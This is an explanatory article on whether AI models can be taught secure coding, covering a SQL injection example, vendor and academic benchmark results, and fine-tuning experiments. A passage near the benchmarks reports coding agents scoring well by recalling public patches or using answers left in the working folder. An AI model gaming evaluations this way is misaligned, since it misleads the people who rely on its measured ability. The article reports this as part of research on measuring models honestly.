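# Whether AI models can be taught secure coding, and the skills this requires

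## The claim that models, not developers, should be taught secure coding

Secure coding is the practice of writing software so that an attacker cannot make it do things its owner never intended. For decades, the usual answer to insecure software was to teach programmers this practice through university courses, workplace training and published checklists. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write much of the code that programmers used to write, and some security specialists have concluded that the models should be taught secure coding instead.

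Roger Grimes, a security adviser at the American company KnowBe4, had urged better training for developers for decades. In *We Need to Teach Our AIs to Securely Code* (October 2025), Grimes called that advice "old news" and wrote: "The time to train our programmers in secure coding has passed." Grimes noted that exploited software flaws played a part in at least a third of data compromises, and that the year's count of publicly known flaws was heading past 47,000. Almost every programmer now used AI, Grimes argued, so AI had to write secure code, but every study Grimes had seen rated it as bad as human programmers or worse. Grimes proposed telling the models to check all input, keep passwords out of the code, and avoid everything on the Top 10, a list of the main risks to web applications from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), but conceded that this must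 be harder than it sounds.

Grimes hedged elsewhere in the post, writing that the time for training people had "possibly" passed and that humans "still need to be in the loop". In early 2026, on The Security Champions Podcast's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity*, he qualified the claim further. He said colleges should still teach a programming language or two, as schools teach mathematics to pupils who own calculators, because AI-written code will break and somebody has to understand it well enough to find the mistake. He also said good AI-assisted coding would demand more maturity from programmers than ever.

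Grimes's employer, KnowBe4, sells security training, and the post ends with an advertisement for the company's AI agents. Seven months later, KnowBe4 (2026) announced a partnership with the training firm Secure Code Warrior to offer secure-coding courses for developers, so it has a commercial interest in both sides of the argument. In July, Grimes's colleague Roberts described developers as the people security training had mostly left out, in *Everyone's a Builder Now. That Changes Security Training* (2026).

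People without a product to sell also support parts of the claim. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in March 2026 that AI coding tools "must be designed and trained from the outset" not to introduce vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's report *RSA Conference*. He was speaking about "vibe coding", which The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes as software development with AI tools and minimal human input. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that individual users should not bear the burden of securing AI-generated code alone, and that AI developers are among those who should share it. Neither Horne nor CSET concludes that people can stop learning secure coding.

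### A query that works and is still insecure

A short example shows what a model would have to learn. Suppose a bank has a web page on which customers type a name and see a balance. Behind the page, the program sends a query to a database in SQL, the standard language for such queries. A programmer can build the query by joining strings of text:

```
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name + "'"
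```

Or the programmer can write the command with a placeholder and hand over the name separately, which makes it a parameterised query, or prepared statement:

```
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = ?"
run(query, name)
```

Both versions return tom's balance if a customer types `tom`. But if an attacker types `tom' or '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name early in the joined version, and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the page shows every customer's balance. In the parameterised version, the database receives the complete command first and the name afterwards, purely as data, so it looks for a customer whose name is that whole string and finds nobody. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives a similar pair of examples in Java and recommends teaching developers to write parameterised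 queries.

A functional test checks whether code does what somebody asked for, and both versions pass it. A security test checks whether code withstands a particular attack, and only the parameterised version passes. Secure working code passes both. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines insecure code as code that passes its functional tests but fails at least one security test. Both tests have to run on the same piece of code, because a page that never returned a balance to anyone would pass the security test but fail the functional one. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which some methods for securing code looked effective only when researchers measured security separately. When they measured security and function together, they found that the code had become worse at its job.

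Static analysis inspects source code without running it. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* breaks the attack on the joined query into stages that a static analyser can try to follow: the program reads the input, checks it incorrectly, inserts it into the query, and sends the query, which the database then processes. Tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep search for such paths. They are quick but can raise false alarms, for instance when a joined query's only possible inputs come from a fixed list inside the program.

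A weakness is a type of coding flaw that can lead to a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The joined query is a weakness wherever it appears, and it is a vulnerability if an attacker can get text into it. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list that the American non-profit MITRE hosts, gives each type of weakness a number. SQL injection is CWE-89. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a specific publicly known vulnerability in a specific product gets a CVE identifier instead. The 47,000 flaws in Grimes's count are vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers.

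### What "training" can mean

People in this debate use "training" to mean changing a model's weights, giving it written instructions, or teaching the person who uses it. An argument for one does not necessarily support the others.

A language model's weights are the very large set of numbers that determine its output. Its maker first sets them by pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the text and code in an enormous collection. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as several thousand parameterised queries, and adjusts the weights so that the model's output becomes more like them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from functional and security tests, a static analyser, or another model, called a reward model.

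What a model learns this way is stored in its weights, so every later user benefits without asking, until further training alters it or the maker replaces the model. Whoever holds the weights has to do the training, which for the leading commercial models means the company that built them, while anyone with the hardware and skill can try it on open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights. A model might learn to parameterise queries in Java and still build them by joining strings in Python. Researchers check whether a lesson generalises by testing the model on tasks kept out of the training data.

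Written instructions do not change a model's weights. A security instruction, such as "use parameterised queries for all database access", accompanies a request and has an effect only while it is in the model's context. This matters most for coding agents, which are models with tools that let them read a project, edit its files and run programs. A team can put standing guidance in an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads in every session. The guidance stays with the project, so the same model starts without it in a different project. Users and their employers have to write the file and keep it up to date. Koul (2026), in *The VibeSec Reckoning*, recommends such a "security context file" and argues that prompting an AI to "be secure" is not enough. Grimes's remedy, to tell the models to avoid the OWASP Top 10, sounds more like an instruction of this kind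 than a change to the weights, although the post refers to training throughout. Whether such instructions lead models to write safer code has to be tested by experiment.

Teaching developers secure coding changes neither the model nor its instructions. A trained developer can reject a database query built by joining strings, or ask for a parameterised one from the start. But developers forget what they learned or change jobs, and employers have to repeat the course for each new arrival. The training also works only if somebody reads the code. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) cites a study by Klemmer and colleagues suggesting that developers who do review AI-generated code may overestimate their ability to find its security problems. Han and colleagues note that in automated settings, coding agents write and execute code without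 a human inspecting it first.

### The case for teaching the model

Probably the most practical argument for the claim is that one trained model serves a great many users. A course in secure coding reaches only the people who attend it. If the maker of a popular model trains it to write parameterised queries instead of joining strings, the change reaches every user who asks for a database query, including those who have never heard of SQL injection and are unlikely to specify the safe form. In TechRadar's *AI models can't fully understand security* (2026), the chief technology officer of Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, gives almost the same example: a developer asks for a database query without saying how to construct it, and the model chooses between a prepared statement and string joining. The author is sceptical that models can be relied on at all, but the example supports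 Grimes's argument, because the model's default then determines whether the query is safe.

The same uniformity makes a model's bad habits worse. *SPLASH* (2026) examined 14,495 insecure but working programs, comparing each with the other programs that the same model had written for the same task at the same settings. For 86% of them, all the others were insecure too, so asking the model again is not much of a defence. However, such regular errors give a trainer something definite to correct, which is harder to say of a thousand programmers who each make different mistakes. The errors may also be correctable in practice. In the same study, 6% to 8% of the working programs from two leading commercial models were insecure, compared with 24% to 60% for open models, although the commercial models were tested on a subset of 80 tasks and the open models on the full set.

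Models can often explain flaws that they nevertheless write, which suggests that they have already learned part of secure coding. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the research, traces this observation to early work by Khoury and colleagues, who reported that ChatGPT was aware of potential vulnerabilities but still often generated code that could not withstand attack. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used a mathematical solver to find flaws for which it could produce an input that triggered them. They then gave 89 of the flawed programs back to the five models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. However, the review set contained only flawed programs, so a model could get a perfect score by calling everything vulnerable, and the one model with a perfect score may have done so. Blain and Noiseux also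 founded the company whose analysis tool found the flaws, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

A case that Han and colleagues describe is more telling because it happened within a single answer. They asked an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. In its written reasoning, the model listed # and ? among the characters that would make a prefix invalid. It then wrote a check for only slashes and empty strings, reviewed its draft, judged it sufficient and delivered it. An attacker could put a # in the prefix to send the program's request to a different site. Across six open-weight models and two sets of test tasks, between 5.4% and 61.1% of the answers whose reasoning mentioned security still failed a security test. If a model already has the relevant knowledge, teaching it may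 mostly mean getting it to use that knowledge as it writes code, which is arguably easier than supplying the knowledge from nothing. But the case also shows that a model can state the right fact in its reasoning and still fail to apply it a few paragraphs later.

CSET adds a reason to think that model makers have left room for improvement. The benchmarks they use to compare coding models often test whether code works but not whether it is secure, and CSET suggests that this may encourage them to prioritize functionality over security in training. If so, the weak record of earlier models reflects what their makers rewarded and is little evidence of what training could achieve.

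### Objections in principle

Grimes raised one objection to the claim in the same post, "garbage in, garbage out": models learn from human code, which is full of flaws. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali et al., 2025) traces one flawed snippet through this cycle. The snippet is a few lines of JavaScript that serve files from a folder to a website's visitors. Like the joined query, it inserts the visitor's text into something the program trusts, in this case a file path, so a visitor who types enough "../" steps can get out of the folder and read other files on the machine. The snippet first appeared around 2010 and spread to several programming courses and a Stack Overflow question with more than 758,000 views. Some developers warned about the flaw, but others assured them that the code was safe. Akhoundali and colleagues think this happened because web browsers remove the "../" steps from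 an address before sending it, so anyone who tested the attack in a browser saw it fail.

Their automated search found the flaw in 1,756 open-source projects and confirmed it by exploiting it. They then asked eight chatbot versions, ten times each, to write a simple file server, and 76 of the 80 answers contained the vulnerability. When they asked for a secure server, 56 of 80 still did. The chatbots date from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the flaw could still reach newer models the same way. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) found that even the cleaned version of a large public dataset for training code models contained code vulnerable to 6,947 known CVEs. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) warns that once a model has learned insecure patterns in pre-training, correcting them later is "an uphill battle".

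This objection explains where bad defaults come from, but it is weaker evidence that they must remain. Public code contains both parameterised queries and queries built by joining strings, along with much advice on which to prefer. But Veracode's technology chief says in TechRadar that the data carries no labels, so safe and unsafe queries look like two valid ways to complete a request. Fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning with security tests are both ways to add the missing label, though how well they do so is an empirical question.

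Another objection is that the security of code depends on things outside the code. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) studied the datasets that researchers most often use to train and test automatic flaw detectors. The task in these datasets is to decide whether a single function (a self-contained unit of a program) is vulnerable. For more than 90% of the functions they examined, nobody could decide this without further context. For example, one function divides by a number that the rest of the program supplies and crashes if the number is zero, but whether it is ever zero depends on code elsewhere. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) reports a similar result, with a leading AI model judging that 99 of 138 vulnerable functions needed evidence from outside the function.

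This objection applies to some flaws more than others, as the bank's query shows. Parameterising the query stops SQL injection whatever the surrounding code does, so a model can learn to do it as a habit. But the parameterised query will still show tom's balance to anyone who types "tom". Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the program has already checked who is asking, and on who the bank thinks should see a balance. MITRE's glossary has an entry for such problems, which require knowledge of the business to judge and may be hard to detect automatically. Practice on isolated snippets would not teach a model the bank's rules. An instruction file could state them, however, and a coding agent can open the other files in a project, which a detector confined to one function cannot. The TechRadar piece goes further, claiming that models will never fully understand security, partly because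 they can keep only so much text in view at once. That limit belongs to particular products at a particular time, so it seems weak support for a claim about all future models.

Kurt Seifried, chief innovation officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, doubts that models can ever be fully taught secure coding. Seifried told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that software teams have spent 50 years looking for a reliable way to write secure code and have not found one. Some tools eliminate entire classes of flaw, but they don't prevent logic errors or poor architecture, and good steel and concrete don't help "if you build the wrong type of bridge for a given place." Even if models wrote code free of every known flaw, Seifried expects that somebody would discover a new type of flaw in it within a few years. A recent example of a new type is prompt injection,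 in which an attacker hides instructions to an AI system inside ordinary-looking input. Like SQL injection, it exploits a system's failure to keep commands and data apart, but perfect training in database queries would not have taught a programmer or a model to prevent it.

Seifried's point also applies to human developers, so it is more an objection to expecting the teaching ever to be finished than to teaching models instead of developers. It also affects the choice of method. A team can add a newly discovered flaw to an instruction file the same day, while teaching it through the model's weights has to wait for the next round of training. Neither method changes code that the model has already written.

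*AI and Secure Code Generation* (2025), by Dave Aitel, a former National Security Agency computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2024, and the security researcher Dan Geer, questions what a model has learned when it has learned to spot flaws. It separates a hazard, a flaw present in the code, from a risk, a flaw that an attacker can reliably exploit. For example, a web server may contain code that looks seriously flawed in isolation, but the flaw poses no real-world risk if the network configuration or the application's own logic keeps malicious data from reaching that code. Security tools that label code "vulnerable" because it resembles past exploits ignore this difference. Aitel and Geer call such a tool a "pointing machine" and compare it to a child who can name a dog but cannot tell whether it will bite. They want a "knowing machine" that understands how code behaves in its real surroundings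 and therefore which hazards matter.

Aitel and Geer regard language models as a promising step towards the second, because a model can work through how a program would run and what an attacker might try. A training score that only counts suspicious patterns teaches a model to avoid joined queries, which is useful, but not to check whether the person viewing a balance is allowed to see it. Some flaws have no such pattern. Aitel and Geer mention Spectre, a vulnerability made public in 2018 that involved no single faulty line of code. Attackers could extract secrets from a computer through the interaction of software and hardware that each worked correctly.

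## How securely released models write code

The baseline for judging whether teaching a model secure coding works is the code it writes when nobody mentions security. Veracode, the code-scanning company, has tested such code every few months since July 2025. Its testers deliberately leave security out of the request because they believe programmers mostly think about what code should do and do not always notice when a request has security implications.

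Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes a test of 80 tasks, each a single function with a piece missing. A comment in the gap describes what the missing code should do, and a programmer could fill the gap in at least one secure and one insecure way. The model receives only the function, the comment and an instruction to complete the code. Veracode then runs its own static analyser on the result. The pass rate is the share of tasks that the model completed securely.

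The tasks cover four languages (Python, JavaScript, C# and Java) and four weaknesses (SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection). There are five tasks for each pairing of language and weakness. Weak cryptography means protecting data with a method that attackers know how to break. In cross-site scripting, a program puts a visitor's text into a web page without neutralising it, so an attacker can submit a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. In log injection, a program copies a user's text unfiltered into the record it keeps of its own activity, so an attacker can include a line break and forge an entry.

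Veracode left out flaws such as the file-server vulnerability that Akhoundali and colleagues traced, because the right defence depends on which files an application is meant to share. Its test therefore covers flaws where one choice is generally safe, and these are probably the easiest kind to teach.

### The scores since 2025

In July 2025, Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported that more than 100 models chose the insecure option 45% of the time, for an average pass rate of 55%. Three months later, Veracode (2025) reported pass rates of 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5, compared with 49% to 59% for recent models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Qwen.

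The average barely changed for most of the next year. It was still 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in the summer report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 models in the summer round, at 68%, and six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. Almost all their code compiled, so the models had learned to write valid code in the four languages, but that code had not become much more secure.

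In the latest round, from October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported an average score of 62%, which it called the first meaningful gain since 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first place with 73%. Veracode called this a record and gave the previous high as 68%, but GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% a year earlier. Each of the test's 80 tasks is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the new leaders are at most one task ahead of GPT-5 Mini.

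Differences of a few points between individual models mean little for the same reason. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports an August 2026 retest of OpenAI's newest model at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% overall, two points more than GPT-5.5, but its Python score rose from 70% to 85%. There are 20 Python tasks, so the 15-point gain amounts to three more secure answers. Veracode warns against reading the gain as a general improvement in Python applications.

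The rise in the average is also weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October. Part of the six-point gain may come from this change in the list, and the higher average does not show that any one model improved. Vonk, a blogger who uses Claude Opus 5.5 to build the site that hosts the post, also notes that the weakest models in October still scored only 44% to 50%.

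### Easy and hard weaknesses

Models did much better on some of the four weaknesses than on others, which the averages don't show. The table gives the share of tasks that models completed securely. The figures come from Veracode's spring and summer publications, except those for October, which come from Vonk's account of Veracode's figures.

| Weakness | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
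|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 13% |

Veracode attributes the split to how much of the program a model needs to see. Parameterising a query works in any program. Whether text needs cleaning before it goes into a web page or a log depends on whether it came from a user. The code that shows this may be in another function or file, which a model given only one function cannot see. In the summer report, Veracode concluded that more training data would not solve this problem and called it "an architectural limitation".

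The table probably understates what the newest models can do, so teaching may have a higher ceiling for two of the four weaknesses than the table suggests. Each weakness accounts for a quarter of the tasks, so the overall average should be close to the average of the four rows. But the summer column averages 49%, while the headline figure is 56%. Vonk found a wider gap in October, 50% against 62%, and could not reconcile the two. Most likely, the breakdowns pool all the models Veracode has tested, going back to releases from 2023, while the headline figure covers only the latest batch.

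Results for individual models support this reading. Veracode reported that in the August retest, GPT-5.5 passed 50% of the cross-site scripting tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60%, several times the average in the table. The October leaders must have done fairly well too, if that round kept the same design. A model that scored 73% overall would have passed at least 46% of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks combined, even with perfect scores on the other two weaknesses.

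These scores are hard to reconcile with an architectural limit, at least for cross-site scripting. Vonk explains that the fix is almost always to insert the text with a function that treats it as plain text, or to use a template tool that neutralises it automatically. A model can learn that habit without tracing where the text came from. Models have had more trouble with log injection, which Veracode still called a pronounced weakness of GPT-5.6 Sol. Vonk argues that programmers have no equivalent safe function to call before writing to a log, so they have to trace the data. In a TechTarget interview that Vonk cites, Chris Wysopal of Veracode likewise doubted that the gains in cross-site scripting prove that models can identify which inputs come from users.

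Veracode's scores also do not measure whether the safer code works. The company checks that the code compiles and that its analyser finds no flaw, but it runs no functional tests. Veracode inspected a small sample by hand and found it extremely rare for code to pass only because it did not perform its task.

### Tests of secure working code

In a study funded by Checkmarx, another seller of application security products, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested whether code written by AI models both worked and was secure. Lagonsin (2026) reports the results in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*. Kabanov gave 200 tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some tasks came from CyberSecEval, a benchmark of short snippets, and the rest came from SusVibes, which has models work in open-source projects that once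 had a real vulnerability.

The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers were both correct and free of the flaw the task tested for. Kabanov compared these models with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which earlier researchers had tested on CyberSecEval in 2023. The older models had solved 44% to 61% of tasks, so the ability to write working code had improved much faster than the security of that code. On one benchmark, the model that wrote correct code most often ranked last for security.

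Checkmarx has a stake in such findings, although it said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. The same four models all scored at least 50% in Veracode's summer round. Kabanov's test was harder because answers had to work as well as be secure, and many of the tasks involved whole projects. A figure for how often models write secure code therefore means little without a description of the test.

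Kabanov also looked at whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge. In several of the cases he audited, the exact defence appeared in a model's planning notes but not in its code, much as in Han and colleagues' Qwen example. Telling the models to follow security best practice raised the share of secure working code by only 1 to 8 points on the project tasks. Requiring a threat model first (an analysis of how someone might attack the code) raised the share to 43–49%. A security review afterwards brought it to 47–56%, but used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

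The benchmark *BaxBench* tests the security of generated programs by attacking them instead of scanning their source code. A model has to write a complete back end, the part of a web application that runs on the owner's server and answers requests, possibly including some from attackers. The benchmark has 28 such applications, and the model writes each one once with each of 14 frameworks (ready-made foundations for web programs) across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks.

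BaxBench runs functional tests on the finished program and then tries exploits against it. A successful exploit proves that the vulnerability is real, so this method avoids the false alarms of static analysis, but it can miss flaws for which nobody wrote an exploit. BaxBench's website reports that 62% of the best model's solutions were incorrect or vulnerable. Averaged over the models, around half of the correct solutions were insecure. These figures may predate the models of late 2026, so they can't be fairly compared with Veracode's October scores. They do show that the gap between working and secure code also appears in tests that don't use a security vendor's scanner.

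In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two coding agents to build the same web application, with logins, file uploads, search and administrator controls. They specified the features but left the security choices open. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Each built the application three times from each of two starting projects, for a total of 12 sessions, and Ong and Vikati ran 33 exploit tests on the results. They concluded that the overall scores mostly reflected the framework. Some frameworks supply defences by default, so an agent can produce a safe application without having made a security decision.

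### Why some models do better than others

Veracode attributes much of the problem to training data. In its spring update, the company argues that models learn the patterns that appear most often, and that public code contains thousands of database queries built by joining strings and far fewer parameterised ones. Java has had the worst results throughout the series. In October, models passed 31% of the Java tasks, compared with 57% to 64% in the other languages. Veracode also suspects that models learned from too much old Java, written before modern security frameworks existed.

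Models choose the safe form in more than four out of five SQL injection tasks, so frequency in public code cannot be the whole explanation. If queries built by joining strings really are much more common there, something else in the models' training has outweighed them, possibly the written advice that surrounds the code or later fine-tuning. Either would give some reason to hope that models can be taught the other defences.

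A model's size makes little difference to how securely it writes code. Large models averaged 53% in the summer report and small ones 51%, although the gap was slightly wider in October, at 55% to 51%. Training a model specially for coding does not seem to make its code more secure either. Coding models averaged 51%, one point below general-purpose models.

Reasoning before writing code looked more promising in 2025. GPT-5-chat, a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, scored 52%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, which do, scored about 20 percentage points higher. Veracode attributed OpenAI's lead to "reasoning alignment", meaning that a model evaluates and filters its output in several steps before producing code. These steps are meant to work like an internal code review.

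Across all the models Veracode has tested, though, those that reason averaged 56% and the others 51%. That five-point difference is too small to explain the 20-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat, so the two probably differed in other ways too. Kabanov found that asking models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. In spring 2026, Veracode found GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 no better than the older GPT-4.1, within the margin of error. Its update does not make clear whether they ran with reasoning switched on. If they did, whatever helped GPT-5 did not automatically carry over to its successors.

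The remaining possible explanation is deliberate tuning. MSP Channel's *Why LLMs are plateauing* suggests that the examples OpenAI used to tune GPT-5 may have included high-quality secure code, or taught the model to reason about security trade-offs. This would explain why OpenAI's reasoning models did so much better than others, but it is a guess based on the scores. Veracode's August post argues that many risky choices in Python are short and explicit, such as running a piece of text as a program, so a small set of stronger defaults could raise the Python score without any deeper understanding of security. Veracode says its results do not show why GPT-5.6 Sol improved.

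The laboratories' security products do not show whether their models are deliberately taught to write secure code. Veracode mentions OpenAI's Aardvark and Codex Security, and the security review command in Anthropic's Claude Code, which relies on a specialised prompt. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes another Anthropic tool, Claude Code Security, which scans existing code for vulnerabilities and recommends fixes. Anthropic released it as a limited preview in February 2026. Such tools show that the companies are working on software security, but a model that reviews code on request may still write insecure code when nobody asks for a review. A description of secure-coding examples in a model's training, or of security tests in its reward, would be evidence of deliberate teaching.

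A model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws is poor evidence of how securely it writes code. Veracode reports that in OpenAI's own tests, scores rose from 47.9% for GPT-5.5 to 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 45.8% to 71.2% on SEC-Bench Pro, another security benchmark. Veracode's measure of secure coding rose by two points between the same two models. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find and patch security bugs, also ranks models differently from Veracode. In November, GPT-6 Sol was second with 78%, while a version of Claude Opus 5.5, which had equalled it in Veracode's October round, was ninth with 75%, just behind the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Training a model to be good at security work evidently differs from training it to write secure code unprompted.

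### Why these figures do not measure teaching

Even a large and lasting rise in benchmark scores would not show that companies had deliberately taught their models secure coding. A company can change a model's training data, size, reasoning and fine-tuning between releases, and outside testers see only the combined result. Scores might rise because of deliberate security training, or because the training data includes newer public code that uses safer frameworks.

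The software around a model can also affect its results. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 produced functionally correct code for 84.9% of tasks in the coding tool Cursor and 62.6% in Codex. Its security scores were much closer, at 24.0% and 22.4%. Differences in training can't explain either gap, because both tools used the same model.

Some agents also score well by remembering or finding the answer. *Recall Not Reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), from Endor Labs, describes this after a review of strong early results, especially for Claude Opus 4.8. Benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities have a public solution, which is the patch that the project's developers wrote. Some agents recalled that patch from training, which does not necessarily help them secure other projects. Others found information that the testers had left in the working folder. After Compagna's team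 corrected for both problems, agents remained much better at making code work than at making it secure.

Counting flaws in published software avoids artificial tasks. Researchers at Georgia Tech count published vulnerabilities that they trace to AI coding tools. But such a count depends on how much code people write with the tools, how many of the flaws somebody finds and reports, and how often the tools leave a trace of their use. Veracode estimates that AI now writes roughly half of all new code in teams that have adopted it. If models became a third less likely to introduce a flaw but people used them to write twice as much code, the number of flaws would still rise. A tool that labels its contributions would also have more flaws traced to it than an equally error-prone tool that doesn't.

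Veracode, Checkmarx and Endor Labs sell security products, so they benefit if customers believe that AI-generated code needs checking. Veracode's October post concludes, as Vonk notes, that a mid-range model combined with the company's scanner beats a top model whose code nobody verifies. Veracode also uses its own scanner to grade the models, and it has not published the weighting behind its October average. The BaxBench results make it unlikely that the vendors invented the problem, but the vendors have less reason to look for evidence that models can solve it themselves.

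To isolate the effect of teaching, researchers have to start with one model, change only what they teach it, and give it the same functional and security tests before and after. They can do this with open-weight models.

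## Experiments in fine-tuning models on secure code

A model can learn secure coding from the same material as a human programmer, such as a flawed piece of code next to its repaired version. In fine-tuning, the model predicts each example one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are.

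Security fixes are hard to teach with this method because they tend to be small. The version of the bank's program with the joined query might differ from the one with the parameterised query by only a line or two. If every token counts equally towards the loss, the few that make the query safe have little influence on the weights. Two early methods, SVEN and SafeCoder, therefore calculated the loss only on the parts of a program that a fix had changed, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*, Prashank Kadam's review of 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code.

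### SVEN, SafeCoder and ProSec

SVEN, which Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev published in 2023, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a prefix, a short series of numbers that the model processes before the user's request and that don't correspond to any words. It trains one prefix to make secure code more likely and another to make insecure code more likely. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) re-ran SVEN on a model called CodeGen and found that 93.7% of its code passed the security checks with the secure prefix, compared with 35.2% with the insecure one.

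The secure prefix slightly reduced the model's general ability. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, CodeGen solved 11.7% on the first attempt with the prefix and 14.0% without it. A prefix works only with the kind of model it was made for, so each new model needs its own.

In 2024, He, Vechev and two colleagues published SafeCoder, a method that changes a model's weights to teach it to avoid security flaws. Its security dataset has 465 examples covering 23 types of weakness in six programming languages. Each example pairs insecure code with a secure version, and training makes the model more likely to produce the secure version and less likely to produce the insecure one. SafeCoder mixes these pairs with ordinary requests and answers so that the model keeps its general abilities.

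Both methods relied on fixes that people had collected and checked, which limits how many weaknesses the examples can cover. ProSec, which Xu and colleagues introduced later in 2024, generates its own examples by having a language model write code with a chosen type of weakness and then a corrected version. It uses these pairs for preference training, which teaches a model to favour whichever of two answers to the same request is marked as better.

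In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Jahromi and colleagues report that SafeCoder improved security by about 30% and that ProSec outperformed earlier training data by up to 25.2%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because SafeCoder's developers used models such as CodeLlama and Llama 2, which wrote much weaker code than current models do.

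### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Jahromi and colleagues also ran their own experiment on five models from 2025. They took ten Python scenarios from an earlier study and translated them by hand into JavaScript, Java and Go. Each scenario is a partly written web program with a gap for the model to fill, and targets a type of weakness, such as SQL injection, cross-site scripting or a password written into the code. Every model filled every gap ten times without security advice, which produced 2,000 programs. Depending on the model, between 83% and 90% of the JavaScript programs contained at least one weakness, as did between 40% and 59% of the Go programs.

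The team then tried three kinds of prompt. In the negative-example prompt, they showed the model insecure code and told it not to write anything similar. The checklist prompt listed general rules, such as validating input and preventing cross-site scripting. For the self-written prompt, the team asked each model to write the best instructions it could for producing secure code, then added them to the request.

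For fine-tuning, the researchers wrote 54 secure examples in each language by hand and checked them with CodeQL. Unlike SafeCoder's data, these examples included no insecure versions. The researchers trained each model four times, once per language, and tested it on the original requests without security advice. They tested GPT-5 only with prompting because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for it. The experiment produced 9,600 programs in total.

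Jahromi and colleagues scanned all of them with CodeQL, added a script for flaws that it missed in Go, and checked the findings by hand. Two outside reviewers examined a sample of 96 programs, and their initial agreement with the original assessments was 0.94 and 0.78. The team reported two measures of improvement. One is the fall in the number of programs with at least one weakness. The other adds up the severity of every weakness, on a scale from 0 to 10, and compares the totals before and after:

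improvement = (severity before − severity after) ÷ severity before

Total severity can fall considerably even if the number of flawed programs stays the same. Command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the server, has a severity of 9.8, while an error message that leaks sensitive information has a severity of 5.4. If ten programs each had the second flaw instead of the first, total severity would be 45% lower, but all ten would still be flawed.

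Each cell in the table shows the fall in total severity, followed by the fall in the number of flawed programs, both averaged over the four languages.

| Model | Negative examples | Checklist | Self-written prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% / 23% | 50% / 43% | 69% / 54% | 81% / 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% / 9% | 40% / 28% | 59% / 46% | 81% / 63% |
| o4-mini | 20% / 11% | 43% / 37% | 56% / 42% | 76% / 63% |
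| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 14% / 4% | 40% / 31% | 53% / 40% | 83% / 68% |
| GPT-5 | 9% / 12% | 50% / 42% | 65% / 50% | not available |

Fine-tuning gave the best average result for every model that received it. Across those four models, it cut total severity by 80% and the number of flawed programs by 65%, while the self-written prompt cut them by 59% and 45%. Showing a model insecure code helped least, and in JavaScript it increased the number of flawed programs from three of the five models, possibly because the examples reinforced the pattern they were meant to discourage.

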